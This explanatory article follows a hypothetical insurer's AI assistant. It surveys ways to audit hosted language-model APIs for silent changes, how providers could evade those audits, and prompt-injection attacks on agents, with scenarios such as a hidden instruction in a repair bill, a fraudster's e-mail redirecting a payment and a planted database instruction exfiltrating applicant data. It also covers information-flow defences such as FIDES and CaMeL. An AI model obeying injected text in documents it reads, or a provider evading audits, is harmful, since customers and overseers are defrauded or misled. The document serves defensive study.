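| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the snapshot whose codes varied least, two responses picked at random would have different codes at least 81% of the time. The codes still carry some information, since 121 of the 137 codes for gpt-4o also appeared under gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This overlap fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that snapshot.

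Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names led to a stable configuration. This is fair under their definition, in which "configuration" includes every server and software version. But the codes don't show that the weights or the behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what a code covers, and a large service may spread requests over many slightly different machines. If the insurer based an alarm on these codes, the alarm would go off almost constantly. OpenAI's documentation now marks the field as deprecated, and the company's newer interface doesn't return it.

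### Do two samples come from the same distribution?

Without useful metadata, the insurer has to examine the answers. Comparing them one by one doesn't work, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. But it should give each answer as often as before.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem. Let *P* be the distribution of a reference model's answers to a set of prompts, and *Q* the distribution of the hosted model's answers to the same prompts. The tester uses a sample from each to test whether *P = Q*. To check whether a service has changed, the tester samples *P* from the service's earlier answers. To check whether a company serves an open model faithfully, the tester runs the published weights and samples *P* from their answers.

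Such a test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then compare tests by their power, the probability of detecting a real change. The false-alarm rate needs care in continuous monitoring because false alarms add up. An insurer that tested every hour at 5% would get about 438 a year.

### Comparing whole answers

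Gao and colleagues score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. They then compare similarity within each sample to similarity between the samples:

*D = (average within P) + (average within Q) − 2 × (average between P and Q)*

Suppose the reference model answers "cat" and "car", and the hosted model answers "dog" and "dot". The two answers in each sample match at two positions, so the average within each sample is 2. Of the four pairs between the samples, only "cat" and "dot" match at any position, and they match at one, so the average is 0.25. This gives *D* = 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. If both samples came from one model, answers would be about as similar between samples as within them, and *D* would be near zero.

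The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models, using 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that for quantised versions of smaller models, the power never reached 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is what random guessing would achieve at a 5% false-alarm rate.

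In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% and flagged 11 endpoints, where chance alone would have produced fewer than one. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. On one task, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could alter the output. No single audit cost more than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses.)

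### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The test by Gao and colleagues needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider might notice the repetition. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues send each prompt to the service only once and use real questions people have asked chatbots.

For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model. The software scores every answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens its words tend to be, and then finds where the hosted answer falls among the 100. If the two models are the same, the hosted answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over many prompts its positions *r*, from 0 to 1, should be evenly spread. With *n* positions in ascending order, the test measures unevenness by

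*ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²*

Four evenly spaced positions, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, give a value of 0.02. Positions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78, because the hosted model keeps choosing less likely words than the trusted one. A value above roughly 0.46 occurs by chance only 5% of the time.

A full test takes 100 requests to the service and 10,000 locally generated answers, so most of the cost is the tester's own computing. Zhu and colleagues measured the test's statistical power, averaged over cases in which a substitute model gave anywhere from none to all of the answers. Average power was 86% to 90% when the provider had added a hidden prompt that removed the model's restrictions, 39% to 64% for models quantised to 4 bits, and only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, where rival tests did little better. The method also requires the model's weights, so the insurer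 couldn't use it on a closed model.

### Tracking log-probabilities

On request, some services list the most probable next tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them, with the logarithm of each token's probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −0.69 means a 50% chance. Users can detect small shifts in these numbers that would rarely change the chosen token.

Chauvin and colleagues use them in a very simple way. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. These fluctuate a little even if nobody has touched the model, so the method averages them over many requests. The statistic *S* is the average distance between the old and new averages, taken over all *n* tokens in the lists:

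*S = (1/n) Σ |old average − new average|*

Suppose the lists contain two tokens. Their average log-probabilities were −0.30 and −1.40 in January and are −0.35 and −1.25 in March. The averages moved by 0.05 and 0.15, so *S* = (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10. In probabilities, the first token fell from 74% to 70% and the second rose from 25% to 29%.

A permutation test can check whether 0.10 is unusual given how much the results normally vary, without assuming that the variation follows a particular distribution. Say the insurer made four requests in January and four in March. The software repeatedly shuffles the eight results into two groups of four and recalculates *S* each time. If nothing has changed, the labels "January" and "March" are arbitrary, and many of the shuffled groupings should give an *S* at least as large as the original.

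There are 70 ways to split eight results into two labelled groups of four. Suppose the January values for one token were −0.29, −0.30, −0.30 and −0.31, the March values were −0.34, −0.35, −0.35 and −0.36, and the other token was just as steady. Then *S* reaches 0.10 only for the real grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped, because any other grouping mixes the months and brings the averages closer. The *p*-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below 5%, so the insurer concludes that something has changed. If the values within each month had instead ranged from −0.1 to −0.5, many groupings would have reached 0.10, and the same *S* would not be evidence of a change. With ten requests on each side there are 184,756 groupings, so the software tries a random selection.

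To see how small a change their method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by training them slightly further, deleting some of the weights or adding noise. They compared their method with the test by Gao and colleagues and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Method | AUC | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
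| Model equality test | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The $0.14 pays for one tiny request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Log-probability tracking has a clearer advantage in price than in overall accuracy, where its confidence interval overlaps with that of the algebra questions. But it was much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be removed and the model equality test about half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes a model much less per step.

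### What hourly monitoring found

Because the requests cost so little, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. They compared each day's results with the next day's and flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The shift of 0.10 in the example would have been far too small to flag. Even with these strict criteria, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

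| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
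| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The finding of zero changes for DeepSeek is very weak evidence because it covers only about five weeks on one endpoint. OpenAI's zero is more informative, because its endpoints would have had about six changes at the average rate for all providers. It also suggests that most changes in OpenAI's fingerprint codes have little effect on what users receive, though Ristea and Mavroudis collected those codes later.

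Nobody outside the companies knows what the 37 changes were. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect the published weights to stay put. (Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models, which explains part of that figure.)

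The method's main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. The same research group's next method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At a temperature of zero, tiny numerical noise decides between them, so the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the service then returns the same token every time.

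Getting the same token from three requests with one such prompt is weak evidence of a change, since a model evenly tied between two tokens does this a quarter of the time. But five independent prompts would all stop varying at once by chance only about 1 time in 1,000. This method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, and its inventors found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial set up earlier, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

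### Honest providers differ too

Requiring exactly *P = Q* is too strict when comparing a service with a reference copy, because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose different number formats, default temperatures and system prompts, and some apply penalties that discourage repetition. Each of these choices changes the distribution of answers.

Tests can flag even trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service with their own copy, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged the service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

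Testers can avoid flagging honest differences in set-up by widening the definition of "unchanged". Gao and colleagues' audit flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for 16 to 19 honest set-ups, including several temperatures, penalties, a default system prompt and versions quantised to 8 or 4 bits. It aims to catch a provider that secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model.

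Their method relies on the fact that an honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd. It has three steps:

1. The tester runs each answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how surprising it is. If the total surprise (the sum of −ln *p* over the tokens) is 52, where the model would expect 40 with a standard deviation of 4, the score is (52 − 40)/4 = 3.
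2. The software finds the temperature at which the scores average out closest to zero. This removes most of any shift that affects all the answers.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than any of the honest set-ups would normally produce. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

On 26 real endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, a test using 200 requests had at least 69% power to detect it in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Once Mei and colleagues had adjusted the tests by Gao and by Zhu to tolerate the same honest set-ups, neither could detect 10% substitution. Because both tests had to be adapted, the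 comparison may somewhat understate their power, but it shows how much power a test can lose when it has to tolerate variation among honest set-ups.

The results depend heavily on the list of set-ups. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalties from it, their method flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers. The list can also include set-ups a customer would object to. Several endpoints with 4-bit weights passed audits of short answers, so the audits would not have alerted a customer who had paid for full precision. In one combination, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model and produced long answers, the method's power to detect the substitution stayed at or below 7% even when the substitute produced a quarter of the answers.

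If the insurer compares a service only with that service's earlier outputs, constant differences between providers don't affect the result. A strict test is then more reasonable, although new hardware may still trigger it. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its source, because it can affect the reproducibility of research. A scientist repeating an experiment would probably agree, but an insurer may accept different wording as long as the service still states the deductible correctly.

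### Is a detected change harmful?

These tests measure whether the answers differ, not whether they are worse. On one of Chutes' endpoints, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser. A security fix would also trigger an alarm. Gao and colleagues found that their distance *D* only moderately predicted differences in accuracy on programming problems (*R²* = 0.392). Some pairs of versions were far apart only because they failed in different ways.

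A harmful change can also be hard to recognise. Log-probability tracking can detect a single training step, so it might detect the extra training that gave a model a secret loyalty, but it couldn't show the insurer what the training was for. It would also miss a loyalty that the model already had in January.

An alarm is therefore a good reason to check whether the assistant still meets its specification. The insurer might run a cheap test every hour and repeat its 1,000 test questions when the alarm goes off. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, so it also makes sense to repeat the questions from time to time.

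### How a provider could defeat the tests

A provider that recognised the test requests could answer them with the original model and everyone else with a cheaper one. A test that sends a single letter every hour is easy to recognise. The provider could also store old responses and replay them, though storing responses to every possible prompt would take far too much memory. Ordinary user questions, such as those that Zhu and Mei use, are harder to pick out, but a provider could still make detection harder by substituting only a small share of answers. When 5% of answers were substituted, API-TAIL with 200 requests detected the substitution between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the models and settings.

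Providers can also make testing harder without meaning to deceive anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. At the prices above, this would raise the cost of log-probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which is still very little. Two endpoints on Amazon's service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced, so the tie-breaking method didn't work on them.

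Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the test prompts into a public set, which lets anyone repeat a check, and a private set that changes over time. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the private prompts change, the provider may have tuned its system to pass. The private prompts should come from varied accounts and locations so that they blend in with normal traffic. Even then, questioning cannot prove that the model is the same if the provider knows the questions and has prepared for them.

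## Can inputs corrupt a running system?

One morning the insurer's assistant recommends paying a repair bill that is twice the usual amount. The weights, the system prompt and the serving software all match the hashes the insurer recorded at approval, and the hourly test for changes has raised no alarm. The cause is a sentence in the bill addressed to the assistant. When the next customer uploads an ordinary bill, the assistant handles it correctly.

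Inputs can corrupt a running system because a model's output depends on both its weights and its input. The insurer approved the assistant after testing it on inputs that somebody had thought of, but an attacker can choose others.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to mislead a model, such as the marked stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into the oncoming lane.

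Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on given inputs. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to increase the error. Suppose a simple classifier takes a photograph of 100,000 pixels, each with a brightness *xᵢ* between 0 and 1, and reports a damaged roof if *s = Σ wᵢxᵢ* is above zero. If the attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by *ε* and darkens each pixel that has a negative weight by *ε*, *s* rises by *ε Σ|wᵢ|*. With weights of average size 0.01 and an *ε* of 0.01, the rise is 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.01 = 10. A photograph of an intact roof that scored −5 now scores 5 and is reported as damaged, although hardly anyone would notice a 1% change in brightness.

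Real image models are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in the same way. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can sometimes prepare the image on a similar model, because adversarial examples often work on several models. Developers can train models on such images, but Vassilev and colleagues note that improving either accuracy or robustness tends to reduce the other.

### Prompt injection

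Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct it. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the text in a web page, e-mail or document that the system will read, and the user is often the victim. Attackers can use it to make the system falsify a summary, hide a source or recommend a fraudulent product.

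An injected instruction can do more damage if the system is an agent, meaning that the model repeatedly chooses a tool, such as a search or a bank transfer, and reads the result before choosing the next one. The instruction can make the agent forward private mail or send the same instruction to everyone in the user's address book.

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that better filters won't make language models immune to prompt injection, because the models have no separate channel for instructions. If a developer puts special marks around untrusted text, an attacker can write the same marks. A program can strip out the attacker's marks, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will always treat marked text as untrusted. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that prompt injection might be unsolvable in today's language models. Even if they are right, the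 software around the model can limit what a successful injection can do.

### What remains after the request

The repair bill's effect ends with the request if nobody acts on the assistant's recommendation and the assistant starts afresh for the next customer. An injection lasts longer if the system stores the text, or something derived from it, and reads it again.

Retrieval is one way a planted document can corrupt a running system. The software converts each stored document and the customer's question into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, then gives the model the few closest documents. If the insurer stores 10,000 documents and the software retrieves five per question, a planted document is 0.01% of the collection but can be one of the five documents the model reads. Poisoning a retrieval source can therefore take far fewer documents than poisoning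 training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single document was enough to achieve several of an attacker's aims.

Many agents also keep notes between sessions, such as a customer's preference for contact by e-mail. An injection can add a false note, which the agent will read in later sessions even after someone deletes the original message. Schneier and Raghavan point out that summarising a long conversation can carry the injection into the summary, while deleting the history also removes everything useful in it.

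| Where the text ends up | What it affects | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One request | That answer | The end of the request |
| Conversation history | The rest of the conversation | A new conversation |
| Retrieval source | Every question that retrieves the document | Removing the document |
| Agent's memory | Later sessions that use the note | Deleting the note and anything derived from it |
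| An action, such as a payment | The outside world | Reversing the action, if possible |

An agent's memory is supposed to change, so checking its hash doesn't help much. Recording which message each note came from is more useful. If a message turns out to be malicious, the operator can then find and delete every note that depends on it.

An injection can also damage stored data. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) gives the example of a system that runs code written by its model. If an attacker manipulates the model, the code may corrupt stored data, so a loss of system integrity can lead to a loss of data integrity.

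### Who has to fix it?

The repair bill is an integrity violation under NIST's taxonomy and Schneier's account, but not under Banerjee and Aarne's definition in *AI Integrity*, because nobody modified the system.

The narrower definition is useful in practice because it separates two problems that need different fixes. If someone has replaced the weights file, the insurer can restore the approved one. Restoring the file wouldn't solve the problem with the repair bill, because the approved weights would follow the same sentence again. An engineer who treats both cases as tampering might waste a day looking for an intruder.

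But the narrower definition makes it easy for everyone to disclaim responsibility. If the developer promised only this kind of integrity, it kept its promise by delivering an unmodified model. The insurer didn't alter anything either, yet it paid a false bill. Under the working definition, the assistant lost system integrity, so the insurer has to act even if the developer's model is partly to blame.

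The two definitions are closer when the effect persists. An attacker who gets a false note into an agent's memory has changed a stored part of the system without authority. This is arguably an unauthorised modification, even though the agent's own software wrote the note. It would be odd, though, if the same sentence in an e-mail violated integrity only when the agent saved a note of it.

I think the operator bears most of the responsibility for injection, because the operator decides which sources the agent reads and what it may do, and knows that the supplier register is more reliable than the inbox. Only the developer, though, can retrain a closed model to make it harder to fool. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection can happen whenever a model reads untrusted text, and limit the damage by giving separate models different permissions or by using narrow interfaces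 to untrusted sources. The developer has more to do about adversarial images, because the weakness is in how the model classifies a picture.

### Following one payment

Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program's integrity level falls to that of the least trusted thing it reads. The policy can be applied to an agent. Suppose the insurer's agent reads the claims inbox and can send payments. A manager asks it to pay Hartwell Repairs $1,800 for a roof, using the details in the firm's e-mail from that morning. The e-mail, which a fraudster actually wrote, says that Hartwell has changed banks and gives a new account number.

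With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, the software handles the payment as follows:

1. It labels each source. The manager's request, the system prompt and the supplier register get 1. The inbox gets 0, because anyone can write to it.
2. It carries the lowest label forward. The agent used the manager's request and the e-mail to find the recipient's account, so the account number gets min(1, 0) = 0. The amount came from the manager alone and keeps its 1.
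3. It checks the payment before sending it. The rule requires the recipient to have label 1, so the software refuses and tells the manager why.

An ordinary program makes this check, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It also doesn't depend on detecting the fraud, because the e-mail comes from the inbox and has label 0 however convincing it is.

The agent could instead take Hartwell's old account number from the supplier register, which has label 1. But if the model has already read the e-mail, the label of its whole context has dropped to 0. Every decision it makes afterwards also has label 0, including which firm to look up, so a strict rule would refuse this payment too.

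*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the actions. FIDES stores the e-mail as a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The context keeps label 1, so the agent can look up Hartwell and pay the registered account. If the agent needs a summary of the e-mail, a second, "quarantined" model with no access to tools reads it and stores the result in another variable. The rule can allow untrusted text in harmless places, such as the payment's reference line, while requiring a trusted recipient. It should probably require a trusted amount as well, since a false invoice can do damage even if the account number is correct.

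### A legitimate payment that the rule blocks

Now suppose that Ms Okafor's kitchen has flooded and she e-mails the insurer her account number. The manager asks the agent to pay her $2,400 settlement into that account. The e-mail and the manager's request are both genuine, but the software blocks the payment because the recipient came from the inbox. The labels are the same as in the fraud, so a rule based only on these labels cannot allow this payment and block the fraudulent one.

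A staff member could phone Ms Okafor and approve the account, which would raise its label to 1. This works, but if the agent asks for approval too often, people may start approving without reading, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The insurer could also have customers log in and enter the account number themselves, so that the number no longer comes from an e-mail that anyone could have sent.

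FIDES relaxes the rule in another way, by limiting how much information can pass from the untrusted text to the planning model. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, it can pass on only one bit. A choice among eight registered accounts carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An attacker might still make the agent pay the wrong one of the eight, but couldn't add a ninth account. The method doesn't help Ms Okafor, whose account isn't on the list.

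### How many tasks are left?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Each setting also has tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out by injecting text. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, whose model reads everything directly. All the agents used GPT-4o, and the percentages are the share of tasks they completed without an attack.

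| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rule | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with rule | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, no rule | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with rule | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rule stopped every attack, but it also reduced the basic agent's average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised the average only to 50%. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Newer models would probably do better.

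But a better model can't complete the tasks that the rule is meant to block. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file lowers the context to untrusted, and the rule then forbids the payment. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

The zeros also depend partly on how Costa and colleagues scored the attacks and labelled the data. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three attacks against FIDES with the rule as successful, but they reclassified these after inspecting them by hand. They didn't count an attack if the rule had blocked the action, if the rule permitted it, or if the injected text had changed only what the agent wrote. They had also labelled a data field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An insurer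 has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from, and if it wrongly marks a source as trusted, the rule won't stop an injection from that source.

The exclusion of changed text matters for the insurer's assistant because its main job is to answer questions. FIDES normally checks actions such as payments and treats answers to the user as harmless. An injected instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent would pass it on without breaking the rule. To protect the deductible stated in an answer, the insurer would need another rule, such as requiring every figure to come from the customer's own policy.

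### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading even more strictly. The planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted data. A quarantined model then extracts what the program needs from that data. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before each tool call. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable number of tasks.

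The fixed program isn't enough to protect the payment. If it extracts an account number from the e-mail and pays $1,800 into that account, the fraudster can supply their own number without adding a step. The program then runs exactly as written but pays the wrong person. The security policy has to prevent this by blocking payments to any account number that came from an untrusted source.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports a further gap when several CaMeL agents work together. The researchers built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a messaging agent, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database made the messaging agent also e-mail the applicants' details to an outside address.

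Each agent worked as designed. The database agent and the coordinator treated the database text as untrusted and kept it away from their planning models. But the coordinator sent its summary of the text to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instructions. Biba's guarantee for chains of programs fails here because the coordinator didn't pass on the label marking the text as untrusted.

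Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents send each other trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the labels travel with the data. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% still matters because it is a benchmark average, and an attacker who knows about the gap can aim for it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the most capable models.

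These experiments used no security policies, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans. They don't show how many tasks would be left if the insurer also required a trusted recipient for every payment.

Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "an approval must always come before a payment." The aim is to verify a plan against such statements before running it.

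### Training the model to resist

The alternative is to train the model to give the operator's and user's instructions priority over text in documents. This doesn't require labels, and it wouldn't automatically block Ms Okafor's payment, but it only makes an injection less likely to succeed. The 12.9% is a rough estimate of how often injections succeed against current models without a system like CaMeL, although it doesn't isolate the effect of any particular training. If each attempt had an independent 12.9% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 e-mails would have a chance of 1 − 0.871²⁰, or about 94%, of succeeding at least once.

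Low attack success rates on a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which another language model rewrites the injected text after each attempt, given only whether the attempt worked, as a real attacker might be. Across ten defences tested with five models, fixed tests often greatly overstated the protection. PIGuard, a trained filter, blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini but let 28% of the adapted ones through. In earlier work cited in the paper, attackers with the model's weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

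Defences that restrict an agent's actions generally held up better. Of the five defences that almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent, only Progent, which limits the agent's tools to what the user's request needs, also withstood the adapted ones. These results don't cleanly separate the effects of training and rules, because AutoDojo's category of action-restricting defences also includes some training methods. Still, it makes sense to use the rule to protect payments and training to reduce false answers that no rule covers.

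Neither approach works well when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the text determine the action, as in "Deal with this e-mail", than when the user named the action. The labels don't solve this, because under the rule, an agent that has to read an untrusted e-mail to decide what to do can't then make a payment. The insurer could have staff pick the action and the recipient from a form before the agent opens the e-mail. That would be safer, but the agent would do less of the work.

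## What do standards and laws require?

Whether the insurer must adopt any of these safeguards depends on where it does business and what its assistant decides. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding rule on integrity, but the rule covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The main standards and official guidance are voluntary, although a customer can make any of them binding by writing it into a contract.

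### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provision, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 15*, also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum score, but the declaration gives other people a definite claim to check, much as the insurer's specification does.

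Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or around it. It therefore covers accidents, as system integrity does in NIST's glossary. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, also includes distribution shift in robustness, as when a new X-ray machine produces slightly different images.

On cybersecurity, the article requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address:

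- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means manipulating pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the article describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which arguably covers the hidden sentence in the repair bill.

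The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves a larger gap, because it does not cover a chief executive who approves a hidden loyalty. Article 5 of the Act bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour enough to make significant harm likely. Steering customers to a slightly worse repair firm may not meet that threshold.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group and then learns from its own decisions.

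Fraud checks can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from a northern district and 1,000 from a southern one, and 4% of the claims in each are fraudulent. The insurer's model refers 10% of the northern claims to investigators but 5% of the southern ones. If the model picks claims no better than chance, the investigators will find about four frauds in the north and two in the south. A model retrained on these results, with every unchecked claim counted as honest, will estimate that fraud is twice as common in the north. Investigating a random sample of claims from both districts would provide unbiased data for retraining.

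The rule doesn't make clear whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it every few months. If such retraining doesn't count, the rule would not cover a high-risk system whose next version learns from users' ratings to flatter them.

### Which systems, and from when?

Article 15 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are:

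- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement, and pricing in life and health insurance;
- **2 August 2028** for AI systems that are, or are safety components of, products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

An assistant that answers questions about home insurance is probably not high-risk, so the insurer wouldn't have to comply with Article 15 on either date. The insurer would have to comply if it used the model to price health insurance.

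The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. But the dates are now fixed and don't depend on when the standards are ready. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a broad pause, since the Act's other duties continue to take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, FPF (2026), lists guidelines on risk management and quality management that the Commission has yet to issue.

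The high-risk rules apply to systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore release a hiring system in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 15, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities have separate rules.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests that providers show compliance with documents on the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and with reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Some providers can also rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Under the AI Act, a product that meets that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The provider still needs separate evidence of accuracy and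 robustness.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

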